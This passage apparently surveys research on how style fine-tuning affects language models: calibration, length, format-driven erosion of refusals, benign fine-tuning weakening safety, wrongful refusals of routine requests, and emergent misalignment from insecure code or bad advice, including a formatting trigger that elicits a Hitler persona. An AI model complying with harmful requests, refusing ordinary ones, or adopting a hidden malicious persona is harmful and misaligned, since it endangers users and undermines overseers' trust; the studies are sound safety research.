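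Training a model to sound confident could plausibly make it wrong more often. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which phrases of high certainty in a prompt lowered accuracy. A model that has learned to open with "I'm certain" continues from its own phrase, so its accuracy might fall in the same way. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives overuse of the opener "Certainly" as an example of a habit that doesn't significantly affect other evaluations. It mentions this only in passing, and "Certainly" mostly signals willingness to help rather than confidence in a fact.

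The same paper argues that most mainstream tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. If so, a fine-tune that replaces "I don't know" with confident guesses could score higher on an ordinary benchmark while becoming less trustworthy.

The missing experiment would not be hard to build. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting an answer to sound more or less sure without changing its meaning. Rewriting the answers in one set of conversations both ways would produce training data for a confident fine-tune and its matched control.

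### Calibration after instruction tuning

There is much more evidence on instruction tuning, which turns a base model that only continues text into an assistant that follows requests. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model with a plain prompt, the tuned model with the same prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template, the formatting that labels each turn as the user's or the assistant's.

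On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points but also raised ECE, calculated from the models' own probabilities, by 13.1 points. The chat template added another 2.7 points to ECE, so most of the harm came from the changed weights. The total increase varied widely between models. Over both steps, ECE rose from 5.7 to 10.9 points for Llama-3.1-70B and from 6.2 to 42.1 for the smallest Gemma model.

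*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their tuned versions on three question sets. Stated confidence rose in all nine comparisons, and its calibration improved in six and worsened in three. On a set of easy science questions, for example, Llama's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Its calibration improved because the base model had been underconfident by 33 points, while the tuned one was overconfident by about 8. Calibration measured from the models' own probabilities worsened in all nine comparisons.

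Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuning also made stated confidence worse calibrated. They asked about all four options in turn, so a model that states high confidence in every option scores badly even if its first choice is usually right. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, which probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

The researchers also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. They placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked. They put every option in the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones, so the models had not necessarily chosen these answers. Confidence across four mutually exclusive options should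 sum to 100%, but it summed to between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn. The sum also exceeded 100% in the user's turn, but by less. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

Sycophancy would not predict this, since a sycophantic model should favour the user's answer. It also suggests a simple remedy, showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it before asking how confident it is. Anyone testing a style fine-tune should keep the framing of the confidence question fixed.

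Neither study isolates the effect of style, because instruction tuning also changes what a model says, which requests it accepts and how it formats an answer, usually over several rounds of training. The results show that post-training can worsen calibration while accuracy holds or improves, but they don't show that a confident manner is the cause.

### Training and prompting for length

The best-controlled evidence on length comes from Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning, using a reward model, a network that scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences. In some runs they subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token, and they used matched runs without the penalty as controls. They repeated each setting four times.

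| Measure | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 25 pp | 30 pp | 41 pp |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

When answers became only 17% shorter, accuracy on free-text trivia fell by 15 points. Multiple-choice exam scores didn't show this effect, much as in the warmth experiments. The untrained model and the model trained without the penalty both scored 56% on TriviaQA, so reinforcement learning without the penalty hadn't reduced accuracy. Sycophancy didn't change reliably either. When the user pushed back, the model abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty and 60% with the strong penalty.

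Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as a shift of training pressure from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident text higher, and hedges use tokens, so under a length penalty, dropping hedges raises the reward in two ways. This explanation fits the rise in stated confidence, but that rise was only 4 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the other 15 points came from a fall in accuracy. The explanation does little to account for that fall, because the trivia test asks for only an answer and a probability, which left the model enough room to respond.

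The size of the loss is also uncertain. With the strong penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Testing an equally strong penalty on an irrelevant feature would help show whether brevity caused the loss or whether any large distortion of the reward would have.

Prompts for brevity can also reduce accuracy. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based on true and false material, with either a neutral system prompt or one such as "Answer the question briefly". The short-answer prompts made models worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%, and the decline was significant in 11 of the 17. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a brief answer leaves no space to explain what is wrong with a false premise.

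Asking a model for longer answers can also lower their factual accuracy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length. They split each answer into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and Google. These sources supported 94.5% of the facts in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. For the other subjects, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of facts grows in proportion to length, the longer biographies contain nearly nine times as many errors and almost five times as many correct facts.

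Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. To see whether early mistakes cause later ones, they put an error into the first sentence of each biography, but the sentences after it were as accurate as before. Having a lot of preceding text didn't reduce accuracy either. Accuracy fell when the model stayed on one subject, because it used up the facts it could recall reliably and moved on to others. This seems a good reason to expect that a model trained to "elaborate" would make more errors, particularly about obscure subjects. However, they changed only a prompt, on one model from 2024, and a fine-tuned model could in principle learn to elaborate by explaining its points more fully instead of adding new ones.

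Comparisons of length also depend on what the researcher holds constant. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) asked for concise, neutral or detailed answers to 50 questions about supplied documents. Detailed answers were the least faithful to the documents, but the most faithful after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjusted figure helps show whether the detailed prompt has some effect apart from length. But a model trained to elaborate will give longer answers, so the unadjusted figure describes what users would see.

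Limited evidence suggests that answer length by itself has little effect on refusals. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) examined a vision-language model trained on data that its developers had selected for concision. Its answers were on average 199 characters shorter than those of a comparable model, and 99.9% of that gap came from shorter substantive answers, not from more frequent refusals. The test used ordinary questions, so the result doesn't cover harmful requests.

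*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shortened the explanations of why a request is harmful in safety-training responses from about 361 characters to 98. This had only small, mixed effects on how often models wrongly declined harmless requests. Adding an explicit refusal to the full-length explanations increased wrong refusals.

Conversely, training a model to avoid errors may make it terse as well as cautious, even if the developer didn't ask for brevity. *HARPO* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rewarded only for avoiding unsupported claims. The model soon converged on short, risk-averse answers, and its creative writing score fell from 17% to 10%.

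### When the unfamiliar part is how a model reasons

Length matters most when the model uses the text to reason. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often makes reasoning models worse, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. Other work suggests that how a model reasons matters too, even when nobody meant to change it.

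In these experiments, researchers fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on other models' answers to everyday chat requests. They then tested each fine-tuned model on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores on MMLU and on an instruction-following test mostly held up, but some models did much worse on competition mathematics, which requires long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematical questions from the training data made no difference.

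Imitating a weaker teacher does not fully explain the loss of ability, because Qwen models also lost ability after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. When the researchers linked the new behaviour to a label in the system prompt, the loss appeared only with that label, so the training had not damaged the weights in general.

The researchers tentatively favor the explanation that the students had picked up a style of reasoning they were bad at using. Qwen models normally set out their work with headings and mathematical notation, but they stopped after training on chat answers from Llama-8B, which rarely uses either. The strongest evidence is that a small amount of further training on chat answers the student had written *before* the fine-tune usually restored most of the lost performance, even though those answers had nothing to do with the tests. Starting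 the student's solution with a passage written by its pre-fine-tune version also helped. However, Llama-70B stayed partly impaired when the researchers had updated all its weights.

One side experiment came very close to distilling a single style instruction. Each model was told to talk like a pirate, then trained on its own answers with the instruction removed. The models lost little or no ability, except on the instruction-following test, which directly penalizes pirate talk. Training a model on its own writing in a conspicuously different voice therefore did less harm than training it on ordinary prose from a different model. The experiment measured only benchmark performance, so the pirate-trained models may still have changed in calibration or in how readily they agreed with users.

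This gives developers a reason to have a model rewrite its own answers in the new style, and to test the model on problems that need long reasoning. Training on GPT-4o's unfamiliar style could also have lowered the other four models' accuracy somewhat in the warmth experiments, but it can't easily explain why the warm versions did worse than the cold ones, because GPT-4o wrote the training answers for both.

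## Formatting styles and refusal of harmful requests

A safe model should refuse to help with a crime whatever format the user asks for, but training a model to use a particular format may make it less likely to refuse. A dataset that teaches a model to write lists contains thousands of requests that the assistant answers and usually none that it declines, so the model may also learn to answer everything. Researchers usually measure this effect as harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that a model answers.

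### Harmful requests that ask for a format

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) first tested 36 models that they had not fine-tuned. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public benchmarks and used GPT-4o to strip out any words about how to present the answer, such as "create a list of", leaving only the dangerous subject. Thirty-two models complied more often with the full requests than with the stripped ones. The gap was largest in Mistral's models and small or reversed in the Gemma and Llama families. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference.

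Part of this effect may come from unclear requests rather than from format. Without the words "create a list of", a request only names a topic, and a model may not know what the user wants. However, the effect also appeared in a separate controlled experiment with artificial style phrases.

Xiao and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn to treat a familiar format as a sign of a harmless request. They could check this in the OLMo models because the training data is public. The style phrases that made OLMo models more compliant were more common in that data than the phrases in requests that failed.

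### Fine-tuning on one format

To test the explanation directly, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. In some versions of the data, every request asked for a list, and in others, every request asked for a poem. Another version kept the original mixture of styles, and another removed the style words. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers discarded any related to safety.

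All of this training raised compliance with harmful requests, whatever their style. Compliance rose much more when a request asked for the same format as the training data. Training on lists also raised compliance the most for requests in other styles, and training on the original mixture raised it the least. Replacing some styled examples with unstyled ones removed most of the extra increase for requests in the matching format.

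Xiao and colleagues then trained three models on 10,000 examples in each of six formats. They also tried a remedy, SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples rewritten to ask for the same format as the rest of the data. The table shows the percentage-point change from the original model in compliance with harmful requests in the trained format.

| Format | Qwen2.5-3B | with SafeStyle | Llama-3.1-8B | with SafeStyle | Gemma-3-12B | with SafeStyle |
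|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +26.9 | −0.7 | +28.0 | −3.6 | +7.5 | −3.8 |
| Poem | +29.1 | −5.2 | +39.4 | −1.5 | +28.2 | −0.6 |
| News story | +39.7 | −6.0 | +34.2 | −8.2 | +1.6 | −14.1 |
| Legal document | +70.5 | −6.4 | +56.7 | −8.6 | +43.7 | −4.7 |
| Shakespearean English | −6.0 | −50.5 | +13.2 | −34.0 | +16.0 | −10.5 |
| Code | +11.4 | −0.9 | +36.0 | −8.4 | +2.9 | −3.0 |

Compliance with harmful requests rose in 17 of the 18 fine-tunes without the remedy, and fell below the original level in all 18 with it. Compliance could fall very far for Shakespearean English because the original Qwen and Llama models already answered many harmful requests in that style.

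Matching the format of the safety examples to the training style matters more for some styles than others. In the Llama model trained on poems, 50 safety examples in mixed styles left compliance with harmful requests 17 points above the original level, whereas 50 written as poem requests brought it slightly below. For lists, mixed examples worked almost as well as matched ones. Mixed examples also came within a point of SafeStyle on Dolly, a real instruction dataset that already contains many styles.

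Xiao and colleagues judged usefulness mainly by how often GPT-4o preferred a model's answers to ordinary requests. SafeStyle barely reduced this score, but a model could score well even if it had started refusing harmless requests because they sound dangerous.

These experiments differ from distilling a style instruction because the user's message asked for the format during both training and testing. The model could therefore learn that a request for a poem is usually innocent. A student in context distillation never sees the instruction, so it can't learn from that cue. It could still learn the more general habit of answering, as the smaller rises in other styles suggest.

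### Harmless data with no special style

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it isn't meant to teach a style. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on common harmless datasets made models less safe, though the effect was smaller than with harmful datasets.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (November 2026) show how large and how variable the effect is. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In the main experiment, they trained seven of the models on 1,600 examples from each of five datasets, with three random seeds per dataset. They counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points.

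| Training data | Runs with weakened refusal | Median rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 | 22 pp |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 | 22 pp |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 | 15 pp |

Training on the other two datasets, GSM8K mathematics problems and MedQA medical questions, mostly changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests by no more than a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose rate rose by 23 to 35 points after training on GSM8K.

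Cao and colleagues use "instruction-style" to describe the type of data in the first three datasets, not its tone of voice, so their results estimate drift. One plausible reason for the contrast is that fine-tuning on GSM8K teaches a model only how to solve mathematics problems, while Alpaca covers so many kinds of request that the model learns something closer to "answer whatever the user asks". A style-only fine-tune on everyday conversations is more like Alpaca, so if it makes a model more compliant, the style may not be the cause.

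Three runs with the same model and data typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance, but in one case by 26. A researcher who compares only one warm model with one control could easily mistake such random variation for an effect of warmth.

Shorter training is only a partial remedy. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance typically rose by 22 points over 200 training steps, with 9 of those points coming in the first 25 steps. Full training, which updates all the weights, weakened refusal more than LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. After full training on the instruction datasets, the two models that Cao and colleagues tested complied with 41 to 84% of harmful requests.

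### Recognising harm and answering anyway

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have lost the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but answer anyway. The refusal rate is the same in both cases, so Cao and colleagues examined the models' internals.

At each token it reads, a model computes a long list of numbers called its hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the original model's hidden states whether a request was harmful. They then applied the probe unchanged to every fine-tuned version. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the answer begins, which is part of the chat template.

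At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models (AUROC of at least 0.9987), even in a Ministral model that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

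The models seem to keep the information that a request is harmful but use it less when they start to reply. This evidence is correlational, and a probe can show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The test was also fairly easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusal kept 84% of the original separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer, so the contrast was smaller but still clear.

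Another of Xiao and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this explanation. When they limited how much training could change the first few tokens of an answer, harmful compliance stayed close to its original level or fell in nearly every case, though the models often learned the new format less well. If fine-tuning mainly disturbs how an answer begins, that could also explain why 50 safety examples are enough to undo the damage, since they would only have to restore the model's response to requests it still recognizes as harmful.

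### Personality prompts change refusals in both directions

A style instruction can change what a model refuses even without training. In *Making Your LLMs More Objective*, Cao (2026) put 15 traits into the system prompts of three small models: five adversarial roles, five harmless roles and five personality traits. Some traits made the models answer harmful requests they otherwise refused, and some made them refuse harmless requests they otherwise answered. The harmless roles and personality traits also had such effects.

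Cao uses two measures, trait-induced deviation (TID) and trait-induced flip rate (TFR):

$$\mathrm{TID}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau}\left|R_\tau-R_0\right|\qquad \mathrm{TFR}=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{\tau}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\left[r_\tau(x)\neq r_0(x)\right]$$

$T$ is the number of traits and $n$ the number of requests. $R_\tau$ is the refusal rate with trait $\tau$ in the prompt, and $R_0$ is the rate without any trait. $r_\tau(x)$ and $r_0(x)$ are the model's decisions on a single request $x$, and the bracket is 1 when they differ. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests. With "be blunt" in its prompt, it still refuses 80, but it answers ten that it refused without the trait and refuses ten that it answered. The deviation is zero because the overall refusal rate is the same, but the flip rate is 20% because 20 of the 100 decisions changed.

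Cao's remedy, trait-invariant safety tuning, is close to the reverse of context distillation. A student with the trait in its prompt learns to match a teacher without it. One version uses the same kind of loss as context distillation. The most successful version instead compares hidden states, and only along the four directions in which traits shift them most. The table shows its effect on the flip rate.

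| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | Harmless requests, before | Harmless requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.1% | 4.0% | 21.0% | 7.5% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 18.1% | 4.7% | 20.3% | 7.7% |

The tuned models also refused more harmful requests, while their refusal rates for harmless ones changed by no more than 1.5 points. These averages include the adversarial roles, one of which asks for an "unfiltered" AI, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary personality. The traits were only in the prompt, not trained into the weights, though distillation could pass the altered refusals on to a student model.

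### Accidental links between wording and behaviour

Developers usually assemble training data from many datasets, each with its own purpose and quirks of wording. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn these quirks as cues for how to behave. Most of its evidence comes from Tülu 3, an open model with public training data.

One of Tülu 3's datasets teaches it to reject false premises, and about 250 of its examples are questions about when someone invented something they did not invent. The trained model also rejected true claims of the same form, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained the model on different mixtures of data and showed that the data caused this error. Removing the false-premise examples or adding similar questions with true premises reduced the error, and the models still rejected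 over 90% of the false claims.

Formatting can have the same effect. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting equations, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. Many of the answers in that dataset also use a Python tool that Tülu 3 doesn't have. When the researchers added LaTeX to ordinary questions without changing their meaning, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often, made up the tool's output and got more answers wrong. The researchers also rewrote logic questions to look like data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a Qwen model trained on different data hardly changed.

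Wrongful refusals may have similar causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a routine programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher", and GPT-5.1 refused a legitimate question about the Holocaust. Murray and colleagues could not confirm the cause because they could not inspect the models' training data. They also found the examples with an automated search for failures, so their results don't show how often such refusals happen in normal use. However, the failures were not isolated cases, since the models still failed tens of per cent of the time in most of their tests when the researchers reworded the prompts they had found.

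The wording of refusals in safety data can also affect how often a model declines harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* replaced a single stock refusal sentence with 15 alternatives, ranging from formal to empathetic. Models trained on the varied sentences declined fewer harmless requests. Models trained only on explanations of why a request is harmful did better still.

A style-only dataset can accidentally teach a model to associate a style with other features of the data. If the warm answers come mostly from personal conversations and the plain ones from technical questions, the model may link tone to topic. If none of the warm answers are refusals, the model may learn to associate warmth with complying with requests.

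### Why the warm models kept refusing

Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth training barely changed refusals on AdvBench. Cao and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B, but after they trained it on general and programming instructions, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from under 1% to between 34% and 59%. The choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain the different results, because 520 of Cao and colleagues' 720 harmful requests also came from AdvBench.

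The training data are a more likely reason. About 270 of Ibrahim and colleagues' conversations, a sixth of the total, came from the refusal category, and GPT-4o made them as warm as the rest. The result unintentionally resembles SafeStyle, which needs only one safety example for every 200 others, or about eight conversations in a dataset of this size.

It is unclear how many of the 270 were refusals of harmful requests, though eight is a low threshold. The researchers identified refusals by searching ChatGPT's answers for phrases such as "I apologize" and "Unfortunately", which also occur when a model corrects a mistake or lacks some information. They had also filtered out explicit content beforehand.

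They also used a learning rate one-twentieth of the one Cao and colleagues used for LoRA, so the weights probably changed less. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the warmth training without the refusals and change nothing else.

Cheung and Yang (2026) come closest in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, although they changed both things at once. They made similar warm rewrites of ShareGPT conversations, which they describe as containing no harmful requests or explicit refusals, and trained four small models on them at the higher learning rate. Two of the four complied with harmful requests more often than the original models did.

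That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cheung and Yang counted an answer as compliant unless it contained one of about 30 stock refusal phrases. This method is especially unreliable for warm models. It counts an answer as a refusal even if a sympathetic "I'm sorry" is followed by help with the harmful request, and it misses kind refusals that use unusual words.

Training the models on existing collections of empathetic conversations produced very different results. One collection raised harmful compliance by 22 to 35 points in three of the four models. Another, a set of emotional support conversations, changed it by between −15 and +15 points. An empathetic tone alone therefore doesn't determine how training affects refusals.

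Cheung and Yang think the problem arises because warm replies in ordinary data nearly always go along with what the user wants. They rewrote the users' messages to be blunt and disagreeable, and the assistant's replies to be warm but calming. After training on this data, all four models complied with harmful requests less than they originally had. On the main test, however, only the Llama model's improvement over plain warmth training was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

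Fine-tuning alone cannot explain why the warm Llama models declined fewer medical questions. The cold Llama-70b, which used the same conversations and training settings, declined 710 medical prompts, compared with 633 for the original and 50 for the warm version. But the researchers identified refusals by their wording, so the warm model may have declined some questions in phrases the search missed.

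AdvBench also doesn't test the situation in which a warm model might be most likely to comply with a harmful request. Its requests are blunt commands, whereas the warm models' accuracy fell most when users were sad. Ibrahim and colleagues added emotional context only to factual questions. A harmful request from a distressed or affectionate user would be a harder test, and Xiao and colleagues' results give a reason to run it, since their models were least safe on requests that resembled the training data.

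## Insecure code: the emergent misalignment findings and how far they apply to style

Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious answers to people who had asked for nothing harmful and hadn't mentioned code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is different, because it still does what its users ask. The researchers posted the result in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

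Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can change how a model talks about people, so training on a few thousand warm replies might change more than its tone. That depends on why the code had its effect, which researchers still dispute.

### The code, the questions and the control

Each training example paired an ordinary request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user hadn't asked for the flaw, and the assistant didn't mention it. Betley and colleagues removed comments and security-related wording so the examples looked like normal programming help. They then asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and one about what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers.

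The trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. The rate depends heavily on the questions and the model. A referee points out in the *Peer Review File* for the *Nature* article that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less on 48 further questions, which Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. In reply, they cite a follow-up study in which GPT-4.1, a newer model, reached 48% after training on insecure code.

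Two controls helped isolate the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no broad misalignment. The second control kept the insecure answers and changed only the requests, so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

The two datasets contained the same answers but differed in whether the request explained the flaw, so neither practice at writing flawed code nor the code's vocabulary can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that unrequested flaws imply malicious intent, while a teacher's request gives an innocent reason for them. One referee proposed a simpler reading, in which phrases about teaching act as a strong contextual cue that stops the behaviour from spreading, and the model infers nothing about motives. Choosing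 between these readings would require adding the teaching phrases to the test questions.

Emergent misalignment also differs from weakened refusal. Betley and colleagues trained other models to comply with harmful requests, and those models behaved very differently from the insecure-code ones. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models on incorrect advice in eight areas, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Correct advice in the same areas caused no misalignment. The incorrect advice had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so a loss of refusals can't be the main explanation.

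### Training as evidence about a character

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns in pre-training to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, because predicting a huge amount of text requires it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. On this view, each new training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

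Marks and colleagues put this in words, but Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of it. Let $M$ be a malicious character and $C$ a careful one, and let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the request and answer in example $i$:

$$\frac{P(M\mid \text{data})}{P(C\mid \text{data})}=\frac{P(M)}{P(C)}\times\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,M)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,C)}$$

Suppose the odds that a programmer is malicious start at 1 to 999. A malicious programmer inserts an unrequested flaw half the time and a careful one 1% of the time, so each flawed answer multiplies the odds by 50. After three such answers, the odds are about 125 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, both programmers supply it equally often, so the odds stay the same. The numbers are invented and real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the example shows why identical code could have different effects in the two datasets.

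Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had grown most after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model was writing. Ten features most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

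Several of the other nine features concern tone, including sarcasm, satire, understatement and scathing reviews. This is the most direct link between these findings and style, because it suggests that GPT-4o represents some tones together with bad conduct. However, one of the strongest sarcasm features responds to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, so it mixes tone with content. Strengthening a feature by hand is also different from training a model on accurate sarcastic answers.

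In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Another result, from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), fits the persona explanation less easily. The paper describes four models whose pre-training text differed in what it said about AI. One was trained on extra text about well-behaved AI and behaved better before fine-tuning, but all four became misaligned after training on bad advice. If good role models make an Assistant better, we might also expect them to make it harder to corrupt. The result doesn't refute that explanation, since the pre-training text presumably still contained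 many human villains.

### Harm that spreads to similar prompts

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a fine-tuned model behaves badly on a new prompt to the extent that the prompt resembles its training data. They think talk of an evil persona obscures this more ordinary process.

They measured resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training. They took the model's hidden state for each prompt, $h(x)$, and averaged the hidden states of the training prompts to get $\mu$. The distance between a prompt and the training data is

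$$d(x)=1-\cos\big(h(x),\mu\big)$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Li and colleagues calculated this distance for 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations, and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73. In the original models the correlation was only −0.07.

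The relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result, although the pattern appeared across many layers.

They also changed the format of training data while keeping the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into a programming task and insecure code into a request for advice. The programming versions produced less misalignment in every case, by 52.5% on average. The test questions were conversational, so the advice versions resembled them more closely.

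Results from Li and colleagues count against a single evil persona behind every case of emergent misalignment, though not against several. They took an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction associated with its own misalignment cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from an Olmo model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both models shared one persona, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. Wang and colleagues had already found that different datasets activate different mixtures of features, with insecure code the most distinctive.

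Li and colleagues' direct test of the persona explanation is less convincing. They told untrained models to act evil and found no consistent relationship between distance and evilness, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlations varied widely, and Olmo's was −0.66, almost the same as after harmful fine-tuning. A persona requested in a prompt may also behave differently from one produced by training.

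### Where the predictions differ

The two explanations partly answer different questions. Distance from the training data helps to predict which prompts will make a model misbehave, but it doesn't explain why training on insecure code should lead a model to express contempt for people. The persona explanation accounts for that, but in its simple form it explains little about why only some prompts bring out the behaviour.

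The persona and similarity explanations differ on whether format matters. Under the persona explanation, bad advice should cause the same misalignment as prose or code if it reveals the same character in both. The drop of about half favours the similarity explanation, but the rewriting may also have changed what the answer reveals about the assistant. For example, "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos" is much more personal as a direct statement than as a sentence returned by a program.

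The similarity explanation works poorly for small changes of wording. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens to them, the answers changed a great deal, but distance barely predicted how, with correlations from −0.23 to +0.07. A more complex measure, fitted to the models' evilness scores on other prompts, did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. So distance predicts the effect of changing the subject much better than the effect of changing the wording. This is a serious limitation for a study of style, where the subject stays the same and the wording changes.

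The persona and similarity explanations differ most clearly on harmless training data. If a harmless answer is typical of a particular sort of person, the persona explanation predicts that the model will also take on that person's other traits. Similarity alone gives no reason to expect beliefs or values that the training answers don't contain.

### Outdated bird names

Betley and colleagues tested harmless data in *Weird Generalization* (December 2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 outdated names from John James Audubon's *The Birds of America*. The model then behaved in many other ways as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. That was true from 1876 to 1889 but not in 1838, the date of the book, so the model had picked up a rough period rather than an exact date.

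The bird-name case is closer to style than insecure code is. "Name a kind of bird" has the same sort of answer in either century, and only the vocabulary is old. Yet training on the old names changed what the model presented as fact. The persona explanation readily accounts for this, since a person who uses those names probably lived when they were current. How far a prompt is from the bird questions doesn't explain the model's answer about the number of states.

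In the same project, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each of the 90 answers was innocuous, but together they identified him. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When later prompts included that instruction, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the usual test questions were misaligned.

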